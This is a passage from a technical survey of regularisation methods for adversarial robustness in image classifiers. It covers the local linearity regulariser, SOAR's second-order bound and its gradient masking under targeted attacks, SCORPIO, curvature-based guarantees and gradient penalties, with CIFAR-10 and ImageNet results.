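CURE samples only one point besides x, whereas an attacker may choose any point within the budget. Qin and colleagues therefore proposed a penalty that covers the whole region. Their method searches for the allowed perturbation at which the loss lies furthest from its tangent at x, and penalises that distance.

### The linearity gap

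The tangent predicts that a perturbation δ changes the loss by gᵀδ. The error of this prediction is

$$\mathrm{err}(\delta) = \big|\,\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-g^{\top}\delta\,\big|$$

and the linearity gap is the largest error within the budget:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\mathrm{err}(\delta)$$

If the loss is exactly quadratic around x, its Taylor expansion stops at the second-order term, so

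$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big|\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta\,\big|$$

Under an ℓ2 budget, the gap equals ½ε² times the operator norm of H, so penalising the gap is the same as penalising that norm. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the gap also depends on how well the curved directions line up with the corners of the allowed region. Under both budgets, the gap grows with the square of the budget, and the absolute value makes downward curvature count as much as upward curvature.

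The earlier two-input example, in which FGSM lowered the loss, had the curvature term −20δ₁δ₂ and a budget of 0.2 per input, so its linearity gap is 20 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8. The tangent predicted that the FGSM step would raise the loss by 0.22, but the loss fell by 0.58, so the error was also 0.8.

Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting* that, for a loss with three continuous derivatives, the difference between the loss and its tangent at x is ½δᵀHδ plus a remainder that shrinks with the cube of the perturbation size, where δ is the perturbation and H is the Hessian at x. With a small perturbation budget, penalising this difference is therefore approximately a Hessian penalty. Real losses are not quadratic, so with a larger budget the penalty also depends on how the curvature changes away from x, which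 H does not describe.

The gap also reflects kinks in the loss. In the earlier ReLU example, where the attacker crossed a border between linear regions, the exact second derivative at x was 0.00007, but at a distance of 1 the loss was about 5 above its tangent. Because the change in loss is the integral of the slope along the path from x to x + δ, the gap can also reveal changes of slope partway along, which CURE misses.

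### How the number of attack steps changes the gap

Qin and colleagues measured the gap while adversarially training a WideResNet-28×10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using between 1 and 16 PGD steps per update. They estimated it with 50 steps of gradient ascent on the error. The table gives the gap's order of magnitude during training and each trained network's accuracy under their strongest attack.

| PGD steps in training | Linearity gap | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
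|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | About 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | About 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | About 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | About 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

A gap of 10 is very large for cross-entropy, since a loss of 10 corresponds to a probability of about 0.00005 for the correct class. Between two and four steps, the gap fell by a factor of about 100 and the network became robust. Going from four steps to 16 quadrupled the attack's computation and added 0.23 points, which is within the sampling error of the test set. The failure was hard to detect from clean accuracy, because the one-step network still classified 84% of unchanged images correctly.

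Later measurements on ImageNet agree with this pattern. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* used a related measure, the gap between the loss at a random point between two others and a linear interpolation of the losses at those two. Averaged over 10,000 images, this gap was about a hundred times smaller for an adversarially trained network than for an ordinary one.

### Slope plus gap limits the adversarial loss

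The gap matters for robustness because of a short inequality. Adding and subtracting the tangent's prediction gives

$$\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x) = g^{\top}\delta + \big[\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-g^{\top}\delta\big]$$

The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, and the term in brackets is at most γ(ε, x) in size for every allowed δ. Therefore

$$|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)| \;\le\; |g^{\top}\delta| + \gamma(\varepsilon,x)$$

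In the two-input example, the slope term is at most 0.22 and the gap is 0.8, so no allowed perturbation raises the loss by more than 1.02. The worst one raises it by 0.98. Unlike the distance bounds of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, the inequality does not assume a quadratic loss. However, it is not a usable guarantee for a large network, because a gradient search gives only a lower bound on γ.

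### The local linearity regulariser

Qin and colleagues turned the two terms of the bound into a training objective, the local linearity regulariser (LLR):

$$\ell(x) + \beta_1\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x) + \beta_2\,|g^{\top}\delta^{*}|$$

Here δ* is the perturbation with the largest tangent error. For each batch, training runs as follows:

1. Compute the loss and the input gradient g at every unchanged image.
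2. Draw a random starting perturbation δ within the budget.
3. Compute the gradient of err(δ) with respect to δ.
4. Move δ in the direction that increases the error, using the Adam optimiser, and clip it to the budget.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times, and take the final δ as the estimate of δ*.
6. Update the weights to reduce the ordinary loss, the tangent error at δ* and the slope term.

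LLR still runs an inner search during training, but it searches for the largest departure from the tangent instead of the highest loss. The gradient in step 3 is, up to its sign, ∇ℓ(x + δ) − g, the same difference of gradients that CURE penalises. Since g is already known, each search step needs one forward and one backward pass, as a PGD step does. The weight update takes more computation than in adversarial training, because the penalty contains g and so requires double backpropagation. LLR therefore saves computation only if it needs far fewer search steps. The random start is essential because the error and its gradient are both zero at δ = 0, so the search would never move from there.

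The slope term is harder to justify. The bound involves the slope in every allowed direction, but LLR penalises it only along δ*. A NeurIPS reviewer of Qin and colleagues' paper objected that penalising the length of g would be the natural choice. Suppose the loss slopes along one input and curves only along another. Moving δ* along the sloping input then doesn't change the tangent error, so the slope term depends on where the search started. With cross-entropy, a small gap limits the slope anyway, which may be why this weakness did little harm in practice.

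### Results on CIFAR-10

Qin and colleagues trained networks with LLR, CURE and adversarial training on the same schedule, and tested them with the same attacks. The table also includes TRADES, which penalises differences between predictions on clean and attacked images.

| Network | Method | Clean | Twenty-step attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28×8 | Adversarial training | 85.11% | 56.76% | 48.79% |
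| WideResNet-28×8 | TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 49.48% |
| WideResNet-28×8 | LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 51.13% |
| WideResNet-40×8 | Adversarial training | 85.27% | 57.94% | 49.79% |
| WideResNet-40×8 | TRADES | 88.11% | 53.03% | 50.53% |
| WideResNet-40×8 | LLR | 86.28% | 56.44% | 52.81% |

LLR beat adversarial training on both clean accuracy and accuracy under the strongest attack, which CURE never did. Adversarial training was ahead under the twenty-step attack, so which method ranks as more robust depends on the strength of the attack.

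Covering the whole region seems to add about four percentage points of adversarial accuracy. Without the slope term, the 28-layer LLR network reached 49.38% under the strongest attack, compared with 45.43% for CURE, at nearly the same clean accuracy. The slope term added another 1.75 points of adversarial accuracy and two points of clean accuracy.

The 52.81% figure is one of the most reliable in this literature. Croce and Hein measured 52.84% with AutoAttack, and this was the only one of the 49 models they tested whose reported accuracy AutoAttack did not lower. They point out that the original test took far more computation than theirs.

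The comparison with TRADES is less reliable. Another reviewer noticed that TRADES networks usually have a clean accuracy of 84–85%, but the ones in this comparison had 87–88%, and suspected that Qin and colleagues had not tuned TRADES for robustness. The published TRADES network, a WideResNet-34×10, supports this suspicion because it reached 52.58% under the same strongest attack. LLR's lead over that network is too small to distinguish from chance.

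These CIFAR-10 results do not show a saving in computation. The 28-layer network needed ten search steps per update and the 40-layer network needed fifteen, both more than the seven attack steps that Mądry and colleagues used.

### ImageNet at 4/255

The argument that LLR is faster relies on ImageNet experiments. Qin and colleagues trained ResNet-152s with a perturbation budget of 4/255, using 2 search steps for LLR and 30 attack steps for adversarial training. They also trained a feature-denoising network, an adversarially trained model with extra layers that filter noise from its internal representations.

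| Method | Steps | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 30 | 69.2% | 39.7% |
| Feature denoising | 30 | 69.7% | 38.9% |
| LLR | 2 | 72.7% | 47.0% |

On 128 TPUv3 cores, LLR took 7 hours and adversarial training took 36. LLR used 15 times fewer steps but was only about 5 times faster, because the ordinary passes remain and double backpropagation adds work. The saving also depends on whether 30 steps is a fair baseline for adversarial training.

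The accuracies were measured on 1,000 images, so each has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, well below the lead of 7.3 points. Most of that lead depends on the slope term, however. With the gap term alone, LLR reached 41.3%, only 1.6 points above adversarial training. On ImageNet, then, penalising non-linearity was enough to match adversarial training, but the clear improvement came from penalising the slope as well.

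The attack was also weaker than the one on CIFAR-10. It targeted whichever wrong class currently had the highest score, because trying all the wrong classes in turn could have taken several days even on 50 graphics cards. When Croce and Hein tested another adversarially trained ImageNet network at the same budget, its accuracy was 32.0% under an untargeted attack and 27.7% under the targeted version. The 47.0% is therefore probably a few points too high. The figure for adversarial training may be too high as well, so the lead could shrink or grow under a better test.

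### Why two search steps can be enough

Two-step adversarial training fails completely on CIFAR-10, so it is surprising that two search steps suffice for LLR. Qin and colleagues compared the methods directly on a WideResNet-28×8, using only the gap term in LLR:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 1 step | 88.45% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, 2 steps | 76.63% | 0.0% |
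| LLR, 1 step | 93.03% | 1.6% |
| LLR, 2 steps | 90.46% | 44.5% |

Adversarial training lowers the loss only at the points its attack reaches. If the attack is short, the optimiser can lower the loss there either by making the network robust or by bending the loss surface so that the attack ends at a harmless point. Bending the surface leaves the loss high elsewhere within the perturbation budget, where the training objective does not measure it.

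Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a surface in *SORA*. They used FGSM steps of different sizes to attack a network that had lost its robustness during single-step training at 8/255. A step of 2/255 fooled it much more often than one of 6/255. The network had adapted to perturbations of about the size used in training but remained vulnerable to smaller ones along the same line.

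With LLR, bending the surface raises the penalty. A surface that misleads a two-step attack must depart from its tangent somewhere, and any large departure the search finds can give a useful training signal, even if it is not the largest. The search probably also gets easier as training goes on. For a nearly quadratic loss, the gradient of the tangent error at δ is Hδ or its negative, so the search resembles power iteration and moves towards the directions of highest curvature. A third reviewer asked why minimising an upper bound on the loss increase should work better than minimising the increase itself, as PGD training does, and this is a plausible answer.

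The measured gaps fit this explanation. On the CIFAR-10 test set, two-step LLR produced gaps similar to those from 20-step adversarial training, while two-step adversarial training produced much larger ones. The perturbations that fooled the two-step adversarially trained network also looked like random noise, which is often a sign of gradient masking.

With a one-step search, LLR gave almost no robustness, so a network can evade this search too if the search is weak enough. With two steps, adversarial accuracy was about five points lower than that of the gap-only network in the main CIFAR-10 experiments, although clean accuracy was nearly six points higher.

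### Failure at 16/255

At four times the budget, LLR had no advantage on ImageNet. With ten search steps, it reached 51.2% clean accuracy and 6.1% under attack. A published adversarially trained network reached 64.1% and 6.3%, and a published feature-denoising network reached 66.8% and 7.5%.

Qin and colleagues suspect that the budget is too large. In one of their examples, an attack on a photograph of a bobsled erased the kerb beside it and added faint shapes to the white background. Abad Rocamora and colleagues disagreed after looking at nine ImageNet images attacked at the same budget. They found the perturbations visible, but not strong enough to clearly change what a person would see.

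An unreasonable budget would explain why all three networks did badly under attack, but not why LLR lost so much more clean accuracy than the others. One likely reason is that LLR penalises departure from linearity over a much larger region. For a quadratic loss, the departure at 16/255 is 16 times that at 4/255, yet Qin and colleagues kept the same weight on it and raised the weight on the slope term by half. The training schedule may also have contributed. The paper describes a budget that rises to 16/255 over 90 epochs, but a training run of only 55. If both numbers are right and the increase was linear, the network never trained at a budget above about 10/255.

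### Reproduction and later results

AutoAttack confirmed the accuracy of one trained LLR network, but Ma and colleagues could not reproduce the method. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report lower accuracy for LLR in their comparison of linearity penalties. A PreActResNet-18 trained with LLR for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 reached 42.18% under AutoAttack, compared with 43.60% for CURE and 46.95% for ten-step adversarial training. At a budget of 16/255, LLR reached 16.92% and adversarial training 24.77%. But to save time, they replaced the search for δ* with a random perturbation and squared the tangent error, so their results for this modified method are little evidence about the original.

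The search matters greatly in high dimensions. Suppose H has one non-zero eigenvalue ν, whose eigenvector is spread evenly over all 3,072 pixel values. The largest |δᵀHδ| within an ℓ∞ budget is then 3,072ε²ν, while a uniformly random perturbation gives ε²ν/3 on average, about 9,200 times less. The practical effect shows in an experiment on SVHN, where Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained a network with ELLE, their linearity penalty, which needs less computation and also uses random points. The network's accuracy under PGD at 12/255 was 5.07% without adversarial examples in training, compared with 32.17% when they combined the penalty with FGSM examples.

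In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) judged that LLR's search takes about as much computation as PGD training, and that penalties of this kind do not make networks more robust than standard adversarial training does. The judgement about computation fits LLR's CIFAR-10 experiments, which used ten or fifteen search steps, better than its ImageNet experiment, which used two. The judgement about robustness soon became true of LLR's best CIFAR-10 result. In Croce and Hein's tests, an adversarially trained network from 2020 reached 53.42% robust accuracy without extra data, and another reached 59.53% with it. The best RobustBench entry is now about 21 points ahead of LLR.

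Newer networks have also surpassed the ImageNet result, on a harder test. The ImageNet models in *VanillaBench* have AutoAttack accuracies of 26% to 64% at 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with 75.0% clean accuracy and 53.6% under AutoAttack. It has 50 million parameters, somewhat fewer than a ResNet-152, so size does not explain its lead. These comparisons mix the effects of architecture, training data and method, and there seems to be no published test of LLR with the newer architectures.

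The linearity gap has since also been used to supplement adversarial training instead of replacing it. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022), for example, penalises the gap to prevent catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse of robustness in single-step training. Experiments with a simple network in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) suggest that high local linearity can be sufficient to prevent this collapse but is not necessary.

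## Where the second-order approximation fails

The linearity penalty of Qin and colleagues searches the whole perturbation region because the Taylor expansion at x may be inaccurate there. SOAR (second-order adversarial regularisation), by Ma and colleagues, relies on the expansion instead. Training lowers an upper bound on the loss that the quadratic approximation allows within the perturbation budget. The resulting network did well under PGD, but a targeted attack with a different loss function removed at least two-thirds of its apparent robustness.

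### The SOAR bound

The derivation starts from the second-order expansion, so it drops all terms of third and higher order from the outset. Ma and colleagues combine the gradient and the Hessian in one matrix and append a 1 to the perturbation δ:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}H & g\\ g^{\top} & 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad g^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}\delta\\1\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}\!A\begin{pmatrix}\delta\\1\end{pmatrix}-\tfrac12$$

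This rewriting is exact, but each of the following steps loosens the bound.

Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, no allowed perturbation δ of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean norm above 1.74, so the Euclidean ball of that radius contains every allowed δ. The ball also contains perturbations that the budget forbids, such as one that changes a single pixel value by 1.74, or 55 times the limit. The first-order term has the same maximum over the ball as over the budget if the gradient is spread evenly over all pixel values, but its maximum over the ball is 55 times too large if the gradient is concentrated in one pixel value.

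The extended vector (δ, 1) has a squared length of at most 1.74² + 1 = 4.02. A quadratic form is at most the operator norm of its matrix times the squared length of the vector, so within the budget

$$\ell(x)+g^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta\;\le\;\ell(x)+2.01\,\|A\|_{\mathrm{op}}-\tfrac12$$

This inequality does not account for the last entry of the vector being fixed at 1. If the loss is perfectly flat, g and H are zero and the only non-zero entry of A is the 1 in the corner. The bound then allows a rise of 1.51, although the loss can't rise.

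Finally, the method replaces the operator norm with the Frobenius norm, which can be estimated from random directions. For a ReLU network with ten classes, A has at most ten non-zero eigenvalues, so this step inflates the norm by a factor of at most √10, or about 3.2. Ma and colleagues write the Frobenius norm as the average length of Az for a Gaussian vector z, but it is the square root of the average squared length. The average length is between 80% and 100% of the Frobenius norm, so their formula can fall slightly below the quantity it is meant to bound, though this matters much less than the terms missing from the expansion.

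The squared Frobenius norm of A is ‖H‖²_F + 2‖g‖² + 1, so SOAR penalises both slope and curvature, whereas CURE penalises only a difference of gradients. Ma and colleagues also tested a first-order version, FOAR, which penalises only the size of the input gradient.

### Why the penalty vanishes for confident predictions

Ma and colleagues use logistic regression to illustrate the main weakness of their penalty. If the model has weight vector w and assigns probability p to the correct class, the loss has a gradient of length (1 − p)‖w‖ and a single non-zero curvature of p(1 − p)‖w‖². The same is true of a two-class ReLU network. Both quantities approach zero as p approaches 1, whatever the size of w.

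Let F again be the correct class's logit minus the other class's logit, and suppose that the strongest allowed perturbation lowers F by 10. The table below compares three images that the same model classifies correctly with different confidence.

| Probability of the correct class | Loss at x | Quadratic prediction of the loss under attack | Actual loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 5.61 | 7.80 |
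| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.61 | 5.41 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 3.14 |

The attack succeeds on all three images, since any loss above 0.69 means the image is misclassified. At a probability of 0.9, the quadratic estimate of the loss is too low but still useful. At 0.999, it is about fifty times too low and wrongly suggests that the image is safe.

SOAR's penalty shrinks even faster than the quadratic prediction. If w is spread evenly over 3,072 inputs, its length in this example is 5.75. The penalty then exceeds its value for a flat loss by 4.5 at a probability of 0.9, but by only 0.001 at 0.999. This is partly because the 1 in the corner of A dominates the norm once the slope and curvature are small. FOAR has the same problem, since the first-order increase in the loss drops from 1.0 to 0.01 between the same two images.

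Training can exploit this without making the model more robust. Doubling w doubles F everywhere but doesn't move the decision boundary. For the third image, it cuts the increase in loss predicted by the quadratic approximation from 0.06 to 0.0002, while the actual loss under attack rises from 3.14 to 6.19. The ordinary loss and the penalty therefore both push the optimiser towards an overconfident model.

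Walter and colleagues showed the same effect in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They multiplied the weights of its last layer by factors between 0.25 and 50 and tracked the loss along an ℓ2 attack with 25 very small steps. With a factor of 0.5, the loss rose steadily from the first step. With a factor of 50, it stayed almost constant at first, then rose abruptly. The wide flat region around x gave no extra protection, because multiplying all the class scores by the same positive number changes no prediction.

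### Evaluating the penalty at a one-step adversarial point

To keep the penalty from vanishing, Ma and colleagues evaluate it at a nearby adversarial point instead of at x. They reach this point with a single gradient-sign step of half the budget. For the third image in the table, this step lowers F by 5 and reduces the probability of the correct class to 0.87. A quadratic approximation around the new point predicts a loss of 2.19 at the full budget, much closer to the actual 3.14 than the earlier prediction of 0.06.

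Without this change, a SOAR network kept 89.24% accuracy under a white-box attack, which uses the network's own gradients, but only 2.86% on adversarial examples transferred from another network. Transferred examples are normally weaker than ones made for the network under attack, so this is an extreme case of gradient masking.

The remedy partly defeats the original aim of avoiding attacks during training, because every update now contains a small FGSM attack. The quality of the penalty depends on whether that attack reaches a region where the loss has begun to rise, much as single-step adversarial training depends on its one-step attack.

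A step of half the budget may also be too short. In the example, the decision boundary lies at 69% of the budget. If the weights are four times as large, the model is still 99.95% confident at the halfway point, and the quadratic approximation there gives a loss of 0.11 at the full budget, where the actual loss is 12.4. The penalty can therefore vanish at both x and the halfway point if the network is sufficiently overconfident and the boundary lies beyond both points.

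### SOAR under a targeted attack

Ma and colleagues trained a ResNet-10 on CIFAR-10 with the remedy. It had 87.95% clean accuracy and 56.06% accuracy under twenty-step PGD at 8/255. These figures looked better than those of Mądry and colleagues' much larger WideResNet.

Under AutoAttack's targeted APGD with the DLR loss, SOAR's accuracy was 18.25%, compared with 38.99% for an adversarially trained network. At least two-thirds of the images that SOAR classified correctly under PGD were misclassified under the targeted attack. Because this attack is one of AutoAttack's four parts, SOAR's accuracy under all four can't be higher than 18.25%.

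Overconfidence is a plausible explanation, because it weakens the cross-entropy gradients that PGD follows but not those of the DLR loss. However, the targeted attack also tries nine wrong classes in turn, so this comparison doesn't separate the loss function's contribution to the drop from that of the targets. A more direct test would be to run the original PGD attack after dividing all the logits by a constant.

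*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) describes such a test on GAIRAT, a variant of adversarial training that weights training images unequally. Scaling the logits revealed subtle masking that ordinary attacks had missed. GAIRAT trains on attacked images, so this masking is not limited to Taylor-based penalties and can arise whenever a change to the training loss alters the model's confidence.

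The problem also occurs without any defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied attacks on networks that read marks on ballot papers. Some ordinarily trained networks gave one class a probability of exactly 1. Rounding then left the attacks with zero gradients, which made the networks look robust. A modified DLR loss solved the problem.

### Why CURE lost less accuracy

The same targeted attack lowered the CURE WideResNet's accuracy to less than three points below its reported value. CURE also uses derivatives of the loss, but the two methods take quite different finite-difference steps, which may explain why their results differ.

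If pixel values run from 0 to 1, CURE's step of h = 1.5 along the gradient sign goes 86% of the way to the strongest FGSM perturbation. In the logistic example, the step lowers F by 8.6. This moves the image with a probability of 0.999 across the decision boundary and increases the gradient norm from 0.001‖w‖ to 0.85‖w‖, so the penalty is large even though the loss is almost flat at x.

SOAR uses random directions and a step size of h = 0.01. With a Gaussian direction, the step changes a typical pixel value by 0.01, or 2.6/255. But the changes have random signs and their effects on F mostly cancel, so F typically changes by only 0.06. The finite difference hardly extends beyond the point where Ma and colleagues evaluate the penalty.

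The two penalties also change differently when the logits grow. Doubling w more than doubles the gradient difference in CURE, because the step ends on the wrong side of the boundary, where the loss is steep. The same change reduces SOAR's penalty at x. CURE therefore discourages overconfidence for images whose decision boundary lies within its step, while SOAR can encourage it.

This comparison makes the step size and direction the most likely causes, but no experiment has isolated them. The networks also differed in size, and CURE started from normally trained networks. CURE would fail as SOAR does if the boundary lay beyond its step or its step were very short.

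### How the error grows with distance

Curvature can change greatly within the perturbation budget, and this more general limit causes SOAR's difficulties. Walter and colleagues tracked the sharpness of the loss, based on the last layer's weight Hessian, along a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255. Sharpness peaked at the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero while the loss stayed high. A measurement at either end of the attack would therefore miss the strongly curved region in between.

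In the logistic example with a probability of 0.999, the error grows quickly along the way:

| Fall in F | Quadratic prediction | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0027 |
| 2 | 0.0050 | 0.0074 |
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.139 |
| 10 | 0.061 | 3.14 |

Adding higher-order terms would not solve the problem. With the third-order term, the prediction for a fall of 10 is still only 0.23. The full Taylor series around x converges only for falls of less than 7.6, so at the edge of this budget it does not give the loss, however many terms are included.

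A method can tolerate some error if it uses the quadratic approximation only to choose a perturbation. Write Q(v) for the first- and second-order terms together, R(v) for the remainder, v_Q for the perturbation that maximises Q, and v_A for the one that really maximises the loss. Then

$$\ell(x+v_A)-\ell(x+v_Q)=\big[Q(v_A)-Q(v_Q)\big]+\big[R(v_A)-R(v_Q)\big]\;\le\;R(v_A)-R(v_Q)$$

because Q(v_A) cannot exceed Q(v_Q). The approximation therefore costs the attacker at most the difference between two remainders. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Second Order Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability*, prove a looser bound that also contains the sizes of g and H. In their bound, the remainder contributes a term that grows with the cube of the budget and with the largest third derivative in the region.

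The approximation is much safer at small budgets because this term grows with the cube of the budget. Halving the budget divides the term by eight if the largest third derivative stays the same. But a larger region can include larger third derivatives. In the logistic example, the third derivative is about 100 times larger near the decision boundary than at x.

#### ReLU kinks and the choice of step

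The bound on the remainder requires three continuous derivatives, which a ReLU network lacks at the borders between its linear regions. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) states the same limitation for a penalty based on a local linear description of the network. That description covers only the region that contains x, while PGD can cross into other regions and use the loss gradients there.

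A finite difference detects the kinks at these borders only if its step is long enough to reach them. With a step that long, the result is no longer the Hessian at x, so a bound derived from the Taylor expansion does not apply to it. Smooth activation functions remove the kinks, but a smooth function can still bend sharply between x and the edge of the perturbation budget.

### A second-order method that is nearly adversarial training

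Tsiligkaridis and Roberts use the quadratic approximation more cautiously than SOAR does. Their method, SCORPIO, finds a perturbation v that makes Q large, and then penalises the true rise in the loss at that point:

$$\ell(x)+\beta\,\big[\ell(x+v)-\ell(x)\big]$$

An error in the quadratic approximation can thus lead to a poor choice of v, but it cannot make a high loss at x + v look low.

To find v under an ℓ∞ budget, SCORPIO does the following:

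1. Start from a perturbation along the gradient g.
2. Estimate the gradient of Q at the current v, which is g + Hv, with a finite difference for Hv.
3. Take the sign of every entry and multiply by ε, which gives a corner of the allowed region.
4. Move v towards this corner: all the way in the first round, two-thirds of the way in the second and half of the way in the third.

This is the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, whose iterates stay inside the allowed region and so need no projection. Three rounds take four forward and backward passes, compared with ten for the ten-step PGD that the team used for adversarial training.

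The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The attack was ten-step PGD on the margin between the correct class and its strongest competitor.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 0.3% |
| Gradient penalty | 82.5% | 7.1% |
| CURE | 81.1% | 22.4% |
| SCORPIO, three rounds | 82.7% | 48.7% |
| Adversarial training | 81.7% | 49.9% |

SCORPIO came within 1.2 points of adversarial training. CURE did much worse here than in its original evaluation, which again suggests that it is hard to set up.

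The settings make SCORPIO's success weak evidence for the second-order approximation. With a finite-difference step of h = 1, the estimate of g + Hv is

$$g+\big[\nabla\ell(x+v)-g\big]=\nabla\ell(x+v)$$

This is the gradient of the true loss at the perturbed image, which PGD also uses. With β = 1, the two copies of ℓ(x) in the training objective cancel, leaving only ℓ(x + v). The team used 1.05 for both settings in this experiment, so SCORPIO was almost the same as adversarial training with a three-step attack, and the Hessian played little part.

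Tsiligkaridis and Roberts also used their quadratic search to attack finished networks under an ℓ2 budget. Three rounds of the search did at least as well as ten PGD steps on networks trained for robustness, but the search was much weaker on ordinary networks. The approximation therefore works best after training has made the loss regular, and worst on ordinary networks, which are the kind CURE starts from.

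SCORPIO showed little sign of gradient masking in its developers' tests. The black-box attack SimBA found a stronger perturbation than 100-step PGD for 12 of 1,000 images, compared with 29 for the adversarially trained network. However, the developers did not use AutoAttack, and SOAR also looked robust until Ma and colleagues tested it with a targeted DLR attack.

### Guarantees from curvature alone

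The slope at x can cause an error when the perturbation is small. Walter and colleagues used their curvature measure to derive a radius within which the loss is guaranteed to rise by no more than a chosen amount. They left out the first-order term on the grounds that the trained weights are at a minimum of the loss. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, shows that this step is invalid because training minimises the average loss, so the gradients of individual examples may cancel each other without being zero.

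Opazo's counterexample has three training examples at x = 1, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0. The best classifier gives label 1 a probability of two-thirds. Moving x from 1 to 0.99 then raises the loss of an example labelled 1 by 0.0023, more than 210 times the rise of 0.000011 that the curvature-only formula allows.

The repaired bound restores the slope and replaces the curvature at one point with a limit that holds everywhere. It applies to the features h, which are the inputs to the network's last layer. If d is a change in the features, g_h the gradient of the loss with respect to them, and D the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes, then

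$$\ell(h+d)-\ell(h)\;\le\;\|g_h\|\,\|d\|+\tfrac{D^2}{8}\,\|d\|^2$$

The curvature of cross-entropy along any direction is the variance of the class weights along that direction, and the variance of a quantity with range D is at most D²/4. This limit doesn't depend on confidence, so the curvature term cannot vanish as SOAR's does.

The logistic model's features are its inputs. When F falls by 10 from a starting probability of 0.999, the loss rises by 3.14. The repaired bound on that rise is 12.5, which is valid but about four times the true value. Doubling all the weights would quadruple the bound's curvature term, so a penalty based on the bound would discourage overconfidence.

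Opazo tested the bound on five CIFAR-10 ResNets and 2,048 images by moving the features in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The table gives medians.

| Change, relative to the length of the features | Slope term ÷ curvature-only formula | Repaired bound ÷ actual rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1,060 | 1.04 |
| 0.001 | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.01 | 1.06 | 38 |

For very small changes, the slope accounts for almost all of the rise and the repaired bound is tight. As the change grows, the curvature limit has to cover a wider range of possible behaviour, and the bound soon becomes far too conservative. The repaired bound held in every case tested, whereas a radius based on curvature alone, for an allowed rise of 0.10, failed for 24% of network-image pairs.

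The repaired bound does not yet give a practical replacement for SOAR. Turning it into a guarantee about pixels requires a limit on how much the earlier layers can amplify a perturbation, and for deep networks such limits are usually very loose. Opazo neither trained networks to minimise the bound nor tested them with adversarial attacks.

Taylor-based penalties do not always produce severe gradient masking. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, an ImageNet network trained with a gradient penalty came within five percentage points of the accuracy of adversarial training under AutoAttack.

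## Gradient penalties and smooth activation functions

A gradient penalty lowers the slope of the loss at each training image and contains no second derivatives with respect to the input. If it makes networks as robust as a curvature penalty does, an explicit Hessian term may be unnecessary. Gradient penalties have turned out to be nearly as effective as adversarial training on networks with smooth activation functions, though for years they looked clearly weaker.

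### The worst case for a linear loss

Suppose that the loss is exactly linear within the perturbation budget, so that a perturbation δ raises it by gᵀδ. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker chooses each entry δᵢ separately between −ε and ε, and no choice makes gᵢδᵢ larger than ε|gᵢ|. The FGSM perturbation reaches this limit for every entry at once, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; g^{\top}\delta \;=\; \varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$$

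For a linear loss, adding this term to ℓ(x) gives exactly the objective of adversarial training, without running an attack. Under an ℓ2 budget, the worst-case increase in loss is ε times the Euclidean length of g. With a gradient of (3, −4) and a budget of 0.1, the loss can rise by 0.7 under ℓ∞ and by 0.5 under ℓ2.

Real losses are curved, and Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, worked out how curvature changes the weight that the penalty needs. Their attacker has no fixed budget but pays a cost of ‖δ‖²/(2τ), so a larger τ makes large perturbations cheaper. Against a linear loss, the best attack gains ½τ‖g‖² after paying the cost, which leads to a penalty on the squared gradient norm. If the largest eigenvalue of H is at most C at every input, the attacker gains at most

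$$\frac{\tau}{2(1-\tau C)}\,\|g\|^2 \qquad\text{provided } \tau C<1$$

At τC = 0.5, the penalty needs twice the weight it would for a linear loss. As τC approaches 1, the required weight grows without limit, and beyond 1 the argument gives no bound. A small gradient is therefore enough only if something else keeps the curvature low.

### Early results and the 2019 version for ImageNet

Drucker and LeCun trained networks with a gradient penalty in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data. Several teams later tried it as a defence against adversarial examples. Finlay and Oberman describe the results as mixed and not competitive with multi-step adversarial training. Researchers had also become suspicious of defences that shrink gradients, because many had turned out to rely on gradient masking.

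Their own version avoids double backpropagation, which they considered too slow for large networks. It estimates the gradient norm from two values of the loss:

$$\|g\|^2 \approx \left(\frac{\ell(x+hd)-\ell(x)}{h}\right)^2$$

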